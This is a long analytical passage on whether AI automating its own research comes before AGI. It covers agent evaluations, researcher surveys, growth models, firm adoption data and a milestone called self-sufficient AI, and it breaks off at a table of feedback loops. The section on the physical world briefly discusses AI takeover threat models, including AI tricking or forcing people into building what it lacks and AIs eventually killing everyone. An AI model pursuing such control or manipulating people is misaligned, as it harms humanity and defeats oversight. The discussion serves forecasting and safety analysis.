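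One way an AI might automate research without having the required abilities in a general form is to break the research into small pieces. A very large team could finish some long projects even if each member worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole, provided that each person could test whether their change had helped. AI agents can work like this, leaving notes for one another. The method fails when someone has to understand the entire system before changing any part of it. Large training runs often require that understanding, because a trick that works alone may interfere with a dozen others.

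The other way is for a model to learn judgement in machine learning alone. People's judgement is often limited to one field, and an excellent chemist may be a hopeless investor. If judgement is partly specific to a field, a company could train a model's judgement through thousands of machine learning experiments and get a good AI researcher that was naive about everything else.

Forecasters also disagree about how much judgement AI research needs. Some think progress depends on picking the right idea and applying it at scale, and that an AI able to pick it reliably would already be AGI. Others think most of the labour is engineering, and that engineers with ordinary judgement who worked ten times as fast would speed up research a great deal. Forecasters on either side can agree on what today's models can do and still give very different dates for the automation of AI research.

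### Two imaginary AIs

One can imagine an AI that can do all of machine-learning research, including inventing and testing training methods and building its own successor, but cannot run a small shop. It might order too much stock, give a discount to anyone who asks and forget what it agreed with a supplier a month earlier. Such failures are plausible, since as late as January 2026 Cotra said that Claude Opus 4.5 could not run a vending machine at a profit.

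An AI that can automate AI research but can't run a shop is fairly easy to imagine if thousands of agents each do a small piece of the research, but harder to imagine if a single agent leads a project for six months. Such an agent already keeps to a budget of computing time, honours its commitments and changes its plans when results disappoint, so it is hard to see what else it would need to run a shop, apart from the ability to do physical work. It might do badly at first because nobody had trained it to deal with customers who lie. But it could train itself in simulated shops, since we are assuming it can do AI research, which includes building training tasks. It would probably improve quickly, unless the only way to learn about customers is to spend months serving real ones.

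An AI might come close to meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires only that it can do most economically valuable work, even if it could not judge which experiments were worth running. Such an AI would do every other office job well, including keeping accounts, negotiating contracts, writing software and managing staff. But if its developers asked what to try next, it would offer a thousand plausible ideas and rank them no better than chance.

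Something like this could happen because companies have written down much of the judgement that office work requires, or can find it in millions of past cases. But researchers learn to judge experiments by running them, and the most informative ones can cost millions of dollars each. The AI could partly make up for its poor judgement by testing all thousand ideas on a small scale, but this takes a lot of computing power, and some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. AI would then change most offices while people went on directing AI research, which is roughly the order Erdil and Barnett expect.

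It is possible to imagine an AI that can do all of AI research but not most other work, and one that can do most other work but has no feel for experiments, so the two milestones do not have to coincide. The first AI seems less likely to stay that way, because it could use its research ability to fix its other weaknesses, while the second could not easily give itself a feel for experiments. This gives some reason to expect that even if research automation comes first, the other milestone will follow soon after.

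### Routine and frontier research

A contributor to an online forum for AI forecasters has proposed a distinction that settles part of this dispute. *Routine research* applies known methods to give the next model new skills. Someone picks a skill, collects or generates examples, builds practice tasks, runs the training and checks the result. *Frontier research* produces new methods and theories, which requires mastering ideas that nobody could have taught the researcher beforehand.

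Routine research needs a mostly fixed set of skills, so developers can train an AI to do it much as they train it to do anything else, even if the AI cannot acquire deep new skills by itself. Once it can do routine research, each version could train the next in bookkeeping, then contract law, then running a shop, without anyone at the company having to build the practice tasks. Skills would accumulate until some version could do frontier research too.

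On this view, the automation of routine research is a step towards AGI, and forecasters can usefully give it an earlier date. The automation of frontier research would be a sign that AGI is already here, so forecasting its date separately adds no information about when AGI will arrive. The view implies that people who expect AI research to be automated before AGI are right about routine research but not about frontier research, where the two milestones coincide.

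However, this is a problem for the argument as a whole, because premise 3 is most plausible for routine research, while most of the estimates that support premise 1 assume that AI has taken over all research. The easier version of each premise therefore describes a different event. The argument still works if automating routine research alone would speed up AI progress considerably. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled while people still led the research gives this some support. But the easy gains from known methods may run out, and progress would then have to wait for people to come up with frontier ideas.

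The boundary between engineering and research is also not sharp. An engineer who investigates why a training run failed may fix a bug or may discover something new about training, and nobody knows in advance which it will be.

### What agents can and cannot do so far

The evidence so far shows AI taking over the engineering much faster than the judgement. The eight AI researchers and engineers whom Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected this. All of them said that automation over the following five years would concentrate on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed widely about how far it would go. Two expected that within five years agents would write the code and run experiments from a plain description. Another thought a productivity gain of 20% to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper limit.

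The optimists' forecast nearly came true in little more than two years. But Owen also found that high-level planning takes relatively little of a researcher's time, even though it is crucial to whether a project succeeds. An AI could handle at least half of the hours in this job and still leave its most important part to people.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) distinguish carrying out AI research from making decisions about it. They think that companies, as of around November 2026, are close to handing all of the execution to AI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic estimates that AI does at least large chunks of the task in more than 90% of its research and development work. People still set the overall direction and approve decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive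 training run. But their role is beginning to shrink. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

A safety researcher who gave agents long projects in early 2026 found that they did better on work that is easy to check than on work that is not. On software projects with automatic tests, the agents did what the researcher judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem, where they had to improve something that people had already optimised well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were not very good at finding ideas or choosing which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. This was one person's assessment of a handful of trials, and the research problem was particularly hard, but the gap is very large.

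The same researcher estimated how long a task could be before agents failed at it half the time. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the limit was about 20 times as long as on METR's standard set of tasks. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, it was a third to a half as long as on METR's set. These rough figures imply that the limit for the first kind of task is 40 to 60 times as long as for the second. This suggests that a typical task at an AI company is not especially easy to check, which counts against one of the reasons for expecting AI research to be automated first.

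Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research questions in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They ran two case studies using questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. The study still matters more than most benchmarks because its judges assessed whether the work was good research, and an agent can pass every automatic test without doing good research.

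OpenAI has found that its agents also need a lot of help on shorter work. Pogorelec reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed. Since that figure excludes the tasks they failed, the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks on their own. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Researchers in 2024 had expected debugging to be easy.

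Some evidence points the other way. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI already predicts better than human experts which research ideas will work. AI has also found better solutions than people to a problem in AI safety research. In an early demonstration, an automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Predicting which ideas will work is easier than coming up with them, and getting a paper into a workshop is easier than getting it into the main conference. Still, these results make it hard to maintain that AI will lack research judgement until it can do everything else.

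Premise 3 compares AI research with other jobs, and none of this evidence makes that comparison. Studies of the wider economy usually test something much smaller than a whole job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), for example, describes a survey in which workers judged how well AI did tasks from their own occupations. Of the 18,786 O*NET tasks the survey began with, 11,768 (63%) had an estimated automation potential of at least 10%. Those tasks cover a wide range of work, but 10% is a low bar. Each model answered a single prompt in at most 700 words, which is little evidence of whether it could do anyone's job for six months.

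Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with other kinds of office work would give a fairer comparison. Agents could prepare a company's annual accounts or plan a marketing campaign from start to finish, and the people who did the original work could decide whether to accept the result. If accountants accepted far more of the agents' work than AI researchers do, that would be strong evidence against premise 3.

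### What AI researchers predicted in surveys

Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in 2023 did not expect their own work to be among the first that AI takes over. Grace and colleagues asked them about 39 separate tasks, and research was among the few that they expected to take more than ten years:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replicate a published machine-learning study | 12 | 2035 |
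| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a good paper on it | 19 | 2042 |
| Prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal | 22 | 2045 |
| Every task (HLMI) | 24 | 2047 |
| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 | 2050 |

They put the machine-learning paper five years before HLMI, so they expected AI to be able to do such a study before it could do everything. But they put it two years after a robot can wire a house, which would be surprising if AI research came before most other work. The task was also easier than full automation, because someone would give the AI the research question in one sentence and it would only have to carry out the study.

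The survey separately asked when machines could do the whole job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply than people. HLMI includes every task in that job, so a date later than 2047 would contradict the answers on HLMI. According to AI Impacts, the forecast for the job moved earlier by a quarter of a century between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were 14 months apart. That makes it too unstable to settle whether AI research will be automated before most other work, since the gap might be only a year or two.

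Two forecasts in the table appear to contradict each other, since machines are expected to do every task by 2047 but not to solve the famous mathematics problem until 2050. Different people answered the two questions, and solving a problem no human has solved is arguably not one of the tasks of human workers. Still, it would be unwise to read much into gaps of a few years between such answers.

Respondents who were asked about occupations also named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Computing and mathematics jobs were the most common answer, with 91 responses, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Owen also took the survey to show considerable agreement that AI research is one of the harder occupations to automate fully. This is evidence against premise 3, but there are reasons to discount it. People know the difficulties of their own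 work better than those of a manager or a nurse. Respondents had also just answered a question about automating AI researchers, which may have made them think of their own field. And they answered in 2023, before agents wrote most of the code at AI companies.

### What would follow from each order

The case for the new milestone is strongest if AI automates its own research years before it can do most other work. Progress could then speed up sharply while unemployment and productivity figures and most people's working lives looked normal, and a government that planned around an AGI date would start preparing too late.

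Published forecasts tend to exaggerate how long this period would be. The safety researcher who ran the trials with agents forecast when AI would reach parity in AI research, in Cotra's sense, and when it would be better than top human experts at practically all remote work. The two median dates were about three and a half years apart, but the researcher's median for the time *between* the events was only about one and three quarter years, assuming that the first happens before 2035.

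A forecaster can, without contradiction, give median dates for two events that are further apart than the typical gap between them. Suppose that research automation is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 9 years, and that AGI is then equally likely to take another 1, 2 or 6. The median wait for research automation is 4 years. The nine equally likely totals for AGI are 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 10, 11 and 15 years, so its median is 8. The two medians are 4 years apart, although the typical gap between the events is 2. This happens because each wait could be very long, and these chances accumulate when one wait follows another. Beating the top experts is also harder than matching people, so a forecast for AGI itself would leave an even shorter gap.

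If AI automates its own research only months before most other work, tracking research automation separately would add almost nothing to ordinary policy on jobs and education. Those months could still matter inside AI companies, which would have to decide then whether to let automated researchers build the next model. But it might be impossible to confirm which came first, because the gap could easily be shorter than the uncertainty about the dates, which was four months in the case of when Anthropic crossed its threshold.

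If research automation and AGI arrive at the same time, research automation gives no earlier warning than AGI does. The concept is still of some use because it explains why AI would then improve much faster, which the ability to do most people's jobs doesn't by itself explain. It also gives governments specific things to look at: how many automated researchers a company runs, how much computing power they have for experiments, and who approves their plans.

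Forecasters seem to expect faster AI progress if AI can do research well. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years. Their estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. They might have raised it just as much if asked to assume AGI instead, so the study doesn't show that research automation is the better milestone.

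The automation of AI research is least useful as a milestone if, as Erdil and Barnett predict, AI takes over much ordinary office work before it can do a researcher's whole job. Research automation would still explain a later acceleration, but it would come too late to serve as a warning. Forecasters would do better to watch how quickly AI spreads through ordinary jobs. Erdil and Barnett also expect automating those jobs to create far more economic value than automating research.

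## Whether automating the wider economy matters more

Premise 4 is that AI would gain the abilities it still lacked soon after it took over AI research. In the Epoch AI essay where they also dispute the third premise, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that forecasters are focusing on the wrong event. They expect the largest changes to come from AI doing ordinary work, with research playing a minor part even after AI could do all of it. If they are right, governments should watch jobs and output more closely than what happens inside AI companies.

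### What research has added to growth

Erdil and Barnett write about all research and development (R&D), of which AI research is a small part. They accept that an AI that did all R&D and nothing else would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth. But they deny that R&D would be the most valuable use of an AI capable of it.

They start with the growth of American labour productivity (output per hour of work) between 1988 and 2022.

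| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| All labour productivity growth | 1.9 |
| More and better equipment per worker | About half of the 1.9 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 |
| Private R&D (part of the 0.8) | 0.2 |
| Public R&D (part of the 0.8) | 0.2 |

Growth in total factor productivity is the growth left over after counting extra equipment and labour. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 of its 0.8 points to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 for public R&D, based on an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens that public R&D accounts for a quarter of growth in total factor productivity. Together, private and public R&D account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points of growth, or about a fifth. Much of the remaining growth in total factor productivity comes from better management, practice on the job and the spread of known methods.

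The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. The output elasticity of labour is about 0.6, which means 10% more labour raises output by about 6%. Erdil and Barnett think output responds only about a fifth as strongly to R&D, so 10% more R&D would raise it by little more than 1%. They conclude that anyone who wants the most economic value from AI should automate ordinary labour, because the economy spends the most on it.

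Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could also make growth accelerate. Today a country can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If AI can do the work, the country can build both. Doubling the machines and the AI workers together roughly doubles output, and some of the extra output can be invested in more of both. Productivity also rises with practice, so each round of investment can be faster than the last. They think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more, with formal research contributing little of it.

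The figure of a fifth probably understates research's contribution, because the better equipment also had to be invented. In textbook growth theory, higher total factor productivity makes further investment worthwhile, and the full long-run effect is the original gain divided by labour's elasticity. Dividing 0.4 points by 0.6 gives about 0.67 points, which is still only 35% of labour productivity growth. Even if R&D caused all growth in total factor productivity, an assumption Erdil and Barnett consider unsupported, the estimates they cite would give R&D an elasticity of about 0.3, half that of labour.

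The comparison of elasticities supports their conclusion less than it seems to. Adding 10% to all labour takes about 20 times as many workers as adding 10% to research, but has only five times the effect, so each additional worker is about four times as valuable in research. This calculation is rough, because R&D also needs equipment and takes years to pay off. If the elasticities stayed constant, which is doubtful over such a wide range, AI workers would add more to output in research until the research workforce had roughly quadrupled, which would take only about one AI worker for every seven human workers. After that, most additional AI workers would add more in ordinary work. The first automated workers may be few and expensive, which is a reason to put them into research.

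Companies might still automate ordinary work first, because most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the company that pays for it. This applies less to AI companies' research on their own models, since they can keep at least some of the results secret.

### A gradual and visible takeoff

Erdil and Barnett expect the takeoff to be "diffuse and salient", meaning it would spread across the whole economy and most people would notice it. AI would take over more tasks each year, mainly because companies kept adding computing power, and workers in many industries would lose their jobs in successive waves. Explosive growth would come only after several years or decades of this. By then, public opinion would have changed profoundly, so they think it is a mistake to plan as if voters' views of AI will stay the same.

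In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra worries most that AI's effects on the world will be "back-loaded" because companies will use AI almost entirely to build better AI. The transition could then take a few years, mostly inside those companies, and the public would notice it too late for a considered political response.

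### Where the value comes from and what changes the speed

The argument about value is easy to confuse with an argument about speed. AI research could make AI improve much faster even if it directly added very little to economic output.

Suppose AI would otherwise learn to do most ordinary jobs in 2045, and automating AI research brings the date forward to 2035. Nearly all the extra output of those ten years would appear in the national accounts under work such as bookkeeping, insurance and teaching. AI research would account for a tiny share of it, even though automating that research made all of it come earlier. Erdil and Barnett would be right about where the value came from, and premise 1 would also be true.

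Their figures on value therefore do not count against premise 1, but another part of the Epoch AI essay does. There they argue that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably stop the software feedback loop early. They think the loop would have about a 50% chance of sustaining itself if it needed only research effort, but that this is unlikely once the need for experiments is taken into account.

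Research's past share of growth is also weak evidence about what automated research would do if companies could copy researchers as fast as they could add chips. The 0.4 points measure what a slowly growing workforce of human scientists achieved. Each scientist takes almost three decades to raise and train, and can do only a few hours of hard thinking a day.

Erdil and Barnett reply that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated much of research without dramatically speeding up science. This was a fair point in March 2025, when coding tools were much weaker. The speed-up that METR later found at Anthropic makes it less convincing for AI research, though it may still hold for other sciences.

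Critics of the essay also objected that output is a poor measure of some benefits. A cure for cancer might add little to GDP, but people would value it enormously. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post about an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, suggests that if AI-based research gave the average person several more decades of healthy life, this could matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth.

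Barnett answered critics online by narrowing his claim. He meant that automating R&D alone would raise output significantly less than automating other labour, not that technological progress matters less than other sources of value. Progress depends on much besides research, because someone has to build the infrastructure and tools for experiments and then put the results to wide use. His reply is a reasonable defence of the economics, but it leaves open which kind of automation would do people the most good.

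A country that automated its research on weapons, chips and cyberattacks could also gain more power over its rivals than one that automated its shops and offices, even if its economy grew less. Governments competing with each other might therefore give priority to automating research.

### When the slowest tasks hold output back

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model an economy that needs many different tasks, all of them essential. The scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output, so progress on the other tasks helps less and less.

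How much less depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, in this case between one task and another. Suppose AI did some tasks infinitely well, and these tasks accounted for a share *s* of GDP. If nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti take half of what the economy pays to labour, or about a third of GDP. The formula gives these increases in output:

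| Work that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so in their model an unlimited supply of perfect office workers would raise GDP by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

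The table leaves out the discoveries those workers might make. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, which includes them, ideas lead to automation, automation raises output, and a fixed share of output pays for more research. Growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

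The projections have changed with each version. Jones and Tonetti's draft of January 2026 put the income gain by 2060 at 19%, and their March version put it at 13%. Jones's lecture slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give 15%, if the chart's points stand for the same years as in March. The slides also raise peak growth in the fast scenario to 13% a year, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates to 2040.

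Part of the evidence behind these numbers is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly firms had automated tasks. They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each does. The simulations depend on this advantage, but the minimum falls to 0.1 points if firms automated at only half the speed ChatGPT estimated. The fast scenario also begins with growth above 4% a year, about twice the long-run American average, so it is more a thought experiment than a forecast.

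Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises an objection that matters more for research automation. The model puts ideas about AI in the same stock as all other ideas, so it cannot represent AI research making AI in particular improve faster. Coey adds that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, though firms would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. It also has no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because they think general-purpose robots will take over the remaining human tasks around 2030.

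Jones and Tonetti's model therefore does not test whether automating AI research would speed up AI. It matters for premise 4 mainly because it implies that AI could gain most of the abilities it lacks without a comparable rise in output. An AI able to do every office job might add only 19% to GDP, and firms would need time to achieve even that. This strengthens Kokotajlo's argument against using GDP to judge how far AI has come.

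### Learning on the job

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor doubt that any capability milestone is a good guide to AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology* and *AGI is not a milestone*, both from 2025, they argue that these effects depend on adoption.

In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says adoption takes time partly because AI agents have to learn to handle unusual cases, which often come up only when real organisations use them. People may not want to be test subjects for an agent that books travel while it still makes mistakes. Learning is easier where mistakes do little harm. Narayanan found AI tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because a bad report is less harmful than a bad purchase.

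This challenges premise 4 more directly than Erdil and Barnett's figures do. If AI has to learn many jobs inside hospitals, insurers and shops, automated researchers could design better ways for it to learn, but they would still have to wait for it to gain much of the experience.

Cotra answered that an AI trained on games, code, simulations and work inside its own company might become so good at learning that it would need little practice in a new job. Narayanan agreed that this would count against his view. He said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team could build an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even one too slow and expensive to sell. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable.

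Cotra and Narayanan also had different events in mind, so they could both be right. Narayanan was asking how long AI would take to run whole companies throughout the economy, which he expects to happen gradually over decades. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences might appear. Medicine and law may adopt AI slowly, but people who want to use it for harm do not need a regulator's approval.

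Narayanan said he would substantially revise his views if outsiders could see AI companies letting AI lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 provided some of the access he had in mind, but it found that researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant.

### How firms were using AI in 2026

American firms were still adopting AI gradually in 2026. The share that told the US Census Bureau they used it rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August. This share is a poor measure of how much AI matters to firms, because a firm that uses AI for a few routine tasks counts as much as one that has reorganised its work around it.

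McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found faster adoption among large companies. Of firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Some of the benefit may have gone to customers through lower prices or better service, and this would not show up in profits.

A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, shows how gains can shrink between a task and a finished product. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not increase to match. A developer still has to decide what to build, test it, release it and find users. The result fits Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links. The eightfold rise in code at Anthropic may likewise have produced a much smaller gain in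 research.

So far, the order of events looks closer to what Cotra fears than to what Erdil and Barnett expect. Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled while more than three quarters of American firms told the Census Bureau they did not use AI. However, a doubling at one company is far from the explosive change Erdil and Barnett wrote about, and broad automation could still come first.

### Which forecasts need an economic milestone

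A labour ministry deciding how much retraining to fund needs to know when firms will replace workers, and knowing when AI will take over AI research would be of little help. Even knowing which tasks AI can do may not be enough. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and that they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. He thinks automating three quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages, but automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects for Uber drivers. Jobs forecasters therefore have to consider whether any important tasks in an occupation still need a person.

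Tax forecasts depend on who receives income. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of income that goes to owners of capital may rise to 100%, fall to zero or stay at a little over a third, depending on whether machines eventually do every task. A government that relies on taxing wages would lose most of its revenue in the first case. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth on all three paths looks much the same for 75 years. A treasury would have to track the shares going to labour and capital, because it could not tell from GDP which path the economy was on.

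Growth forecasts depend on adoption and weak links as well as AI's capabilities. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* applies nine published estimates to American GDP up to 2035, and under the sceptical ones the world barely differs from today's. Even economists using similar methods disagree. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7. Knowing when AI could do AI research would not settle their disagreement, which is about how much of the economy AI affects and how much firms save by using it.

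Economic milestones are much less useful to anyone preparing for AI to cause serious harm. In a working paper with the same title as his slides, Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward. Large gains in growth require AI to automate the vast majority of weak links, whereas an attacker may need to damage only one. For example, Jones writes, someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This could happen while most firms were still deciding whether to use AI.

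## Whether control of the physical world matters more

An AI that could do all AI research and every other office job would still depend on people to build and repair the power stations, chip factories and data centres it runs on. Forecasters who fear that AI could escape human control may therefore care more about when it can operate without human physical labour than about when it automates research. Premise 4 addresses this concern only if AI would gain physical abilities soon after automating research, which is far from certain.

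### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Cotra proposed in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI be the milestone for control of the physical world. She defined it as an AI population that, with its chips, power supply and robots, could survive and keep growing without humans. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had proposed a similar definition of AGI the year before.

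Such a population of AIs would first need robots to maintain the power grid and data centres and replace worn parts. To multiply, the AIs could begin by making their software more efficient to fit more copies on the same chips. When those gains ran out, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into them, and build new facilities and power plants. Over longer periods, they would need substitutes for scarce materials and ways to cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

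Cotra prefers this target to AGI partly because people can picture AI running mines and chip factories alone, and will quickly find out whether they disagree about it. The milestone depends on how people use AI as well as on what it can do. If AI could run every power plant but people still did the work, it would not be self-sufficient. Cotra counts this as an advantage. She expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about what will happen rather than about what a word means.

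Cotra also chose the target because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AIs would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would soon stop working because nobody would maintain their hardware. But Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take control of the world while people still did important physical work, and could trick or force some of them into building what it lacked. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions.

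Cotra estimated in January that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, he put his median at 50 years and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

### From automated research to automated production

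Cotra later applied her three thresholds, adequacy, parity and supremacy, to AI production, which covers chips, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. AI would become self-sufficient at roughly adequacy, when machines could barely manage all of this without people. She thinks that by supremacy, AI would beat people at any physical task whose result an outsider could check, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

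In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that once AI reaches supremacy in research, which she expects within about a year of parity, automating production would mainly be a matter of deploying AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she guessed that AI that beat the best experts at all remote work might be running its own chip factories, repairs and supply of raw materials within a year or a couple of years. People could build the first robots for it.

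This order depends on how much data AIs will need to learn physical work. Cotra expects automated research to produce AIs that can learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. If she is right, software progress would remove most of the difficulty of physical work. Otherwise, AI would have to gather experience in each trade only as fast as machines move and break, which could take decades even after AI research had been fully automated.

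### Whether AI would learn physical work quickly

A new factory worker can often learn to run an unfamiliar machine within weeks, which shows that learning from little data is possible. Robots have also begun to benefit from the methods behind language models. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that developers have trained robots on recordings of people operating machines remotely. Such robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require it to reason about space and predict how objects will move.

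But Binder starts from an AI that can do every remote job. Forecasters who expect AI research to be automated early do so because they think it requires much less, so they cannot assume that the first AI to automate research will have all the abilities Binder's argument relies on.

Skill at software may also help little with other work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) uses a simple model of an economy with a core, which includes software, and a periphery, which is everything else. Automated work produces data that help automate similar work. If little of what AI learns from software helps in the periphery, automation takes longer to reach it. The core's success adds to the delay, because investors then earn more there than from less productive machines elsewhere. The model shows how a long gap could arise between automating the core and automating the periphery, but it doesn't measure how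 much an AI learns about wiring a building by writing code.

Some of the data may not exist yet. Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the sensors to record the signals people rely on when handling things. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as radar and laser scanners do in self-driving cars.

Lee's own doubt is about knowledge that nobody has written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of the missing workers knew things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. This counts against Cotra's assumption. People already learn from far less data than AI does, so if Lee is right, learning efficiently would not be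 enough to recover that knowledge quickly.

Cotra has two replies. AI might be intelligent enough to work out the missing knowledge by reading, trying things and experimenting efficiently. Companies may also have trained AI on that knowledge beforehand, because making more chips would be so profitable. The second reply seems stronger, since it doesn't require AI to learn unusually fast, but it means companies would have to start automating the factories well before AI had taken over research. Cotra says her ten-year forecast assumes that companies will automate the physical work and the software work in parallel, so it doesn't predict what research automation would achieve by itself.

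Developers could test the assumption by counting how many demonstrations each new model needs to do an unfamiliar physical task reliably. If that number fell steeply as AI took over more of the research, Cotra's order of events would look much more likely.

### Robot bodies

Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks the main reason is poor control software. Binder agrees, pointing out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks.

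Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A robot can dance more easily than it can pick up something fragile, which takes exactly the right amount of force. He also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years ago he wrote that Starship's small delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. They worked well and the company has grown a great deal, but they are still not everywhere. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to the 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots he thinks would be needed.

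As a rough calculation, suppose factories make 10,000 useful humanoids this year and production doubles every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this pace could just about fit her forecast, but it is too slow for Lee's numbers. The number in use also depends on how long each robot lasts. If each lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working in the tenth year. If each lasted only a week, there would be about 100,000.

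Price is less of an obstacle. Binder reports that the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, leaving out repairs and the cost of running the AI. If the robot worked eight hours a day at a third of a person's speed, it would pay for itself in about a year and still be a good investment, unless it wore out first.

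Lee would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he is wrong. Without one, he expects companies to use specialised machines for 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. Cotra would also count progress by specialised machines, as long as they did a growing share of the work of producing AI.

She also sees a route to self-sufficiency without humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. Neither of them has much evidence, since nobody has built either the AI or the machines.

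### Three feedback loops

Even if robots improve slowly, AI could speed up its own progress through hardware as well as software. Tom Davidson distinguishes three feedback loops in a Forethought post that Cotra recommended in her interview.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
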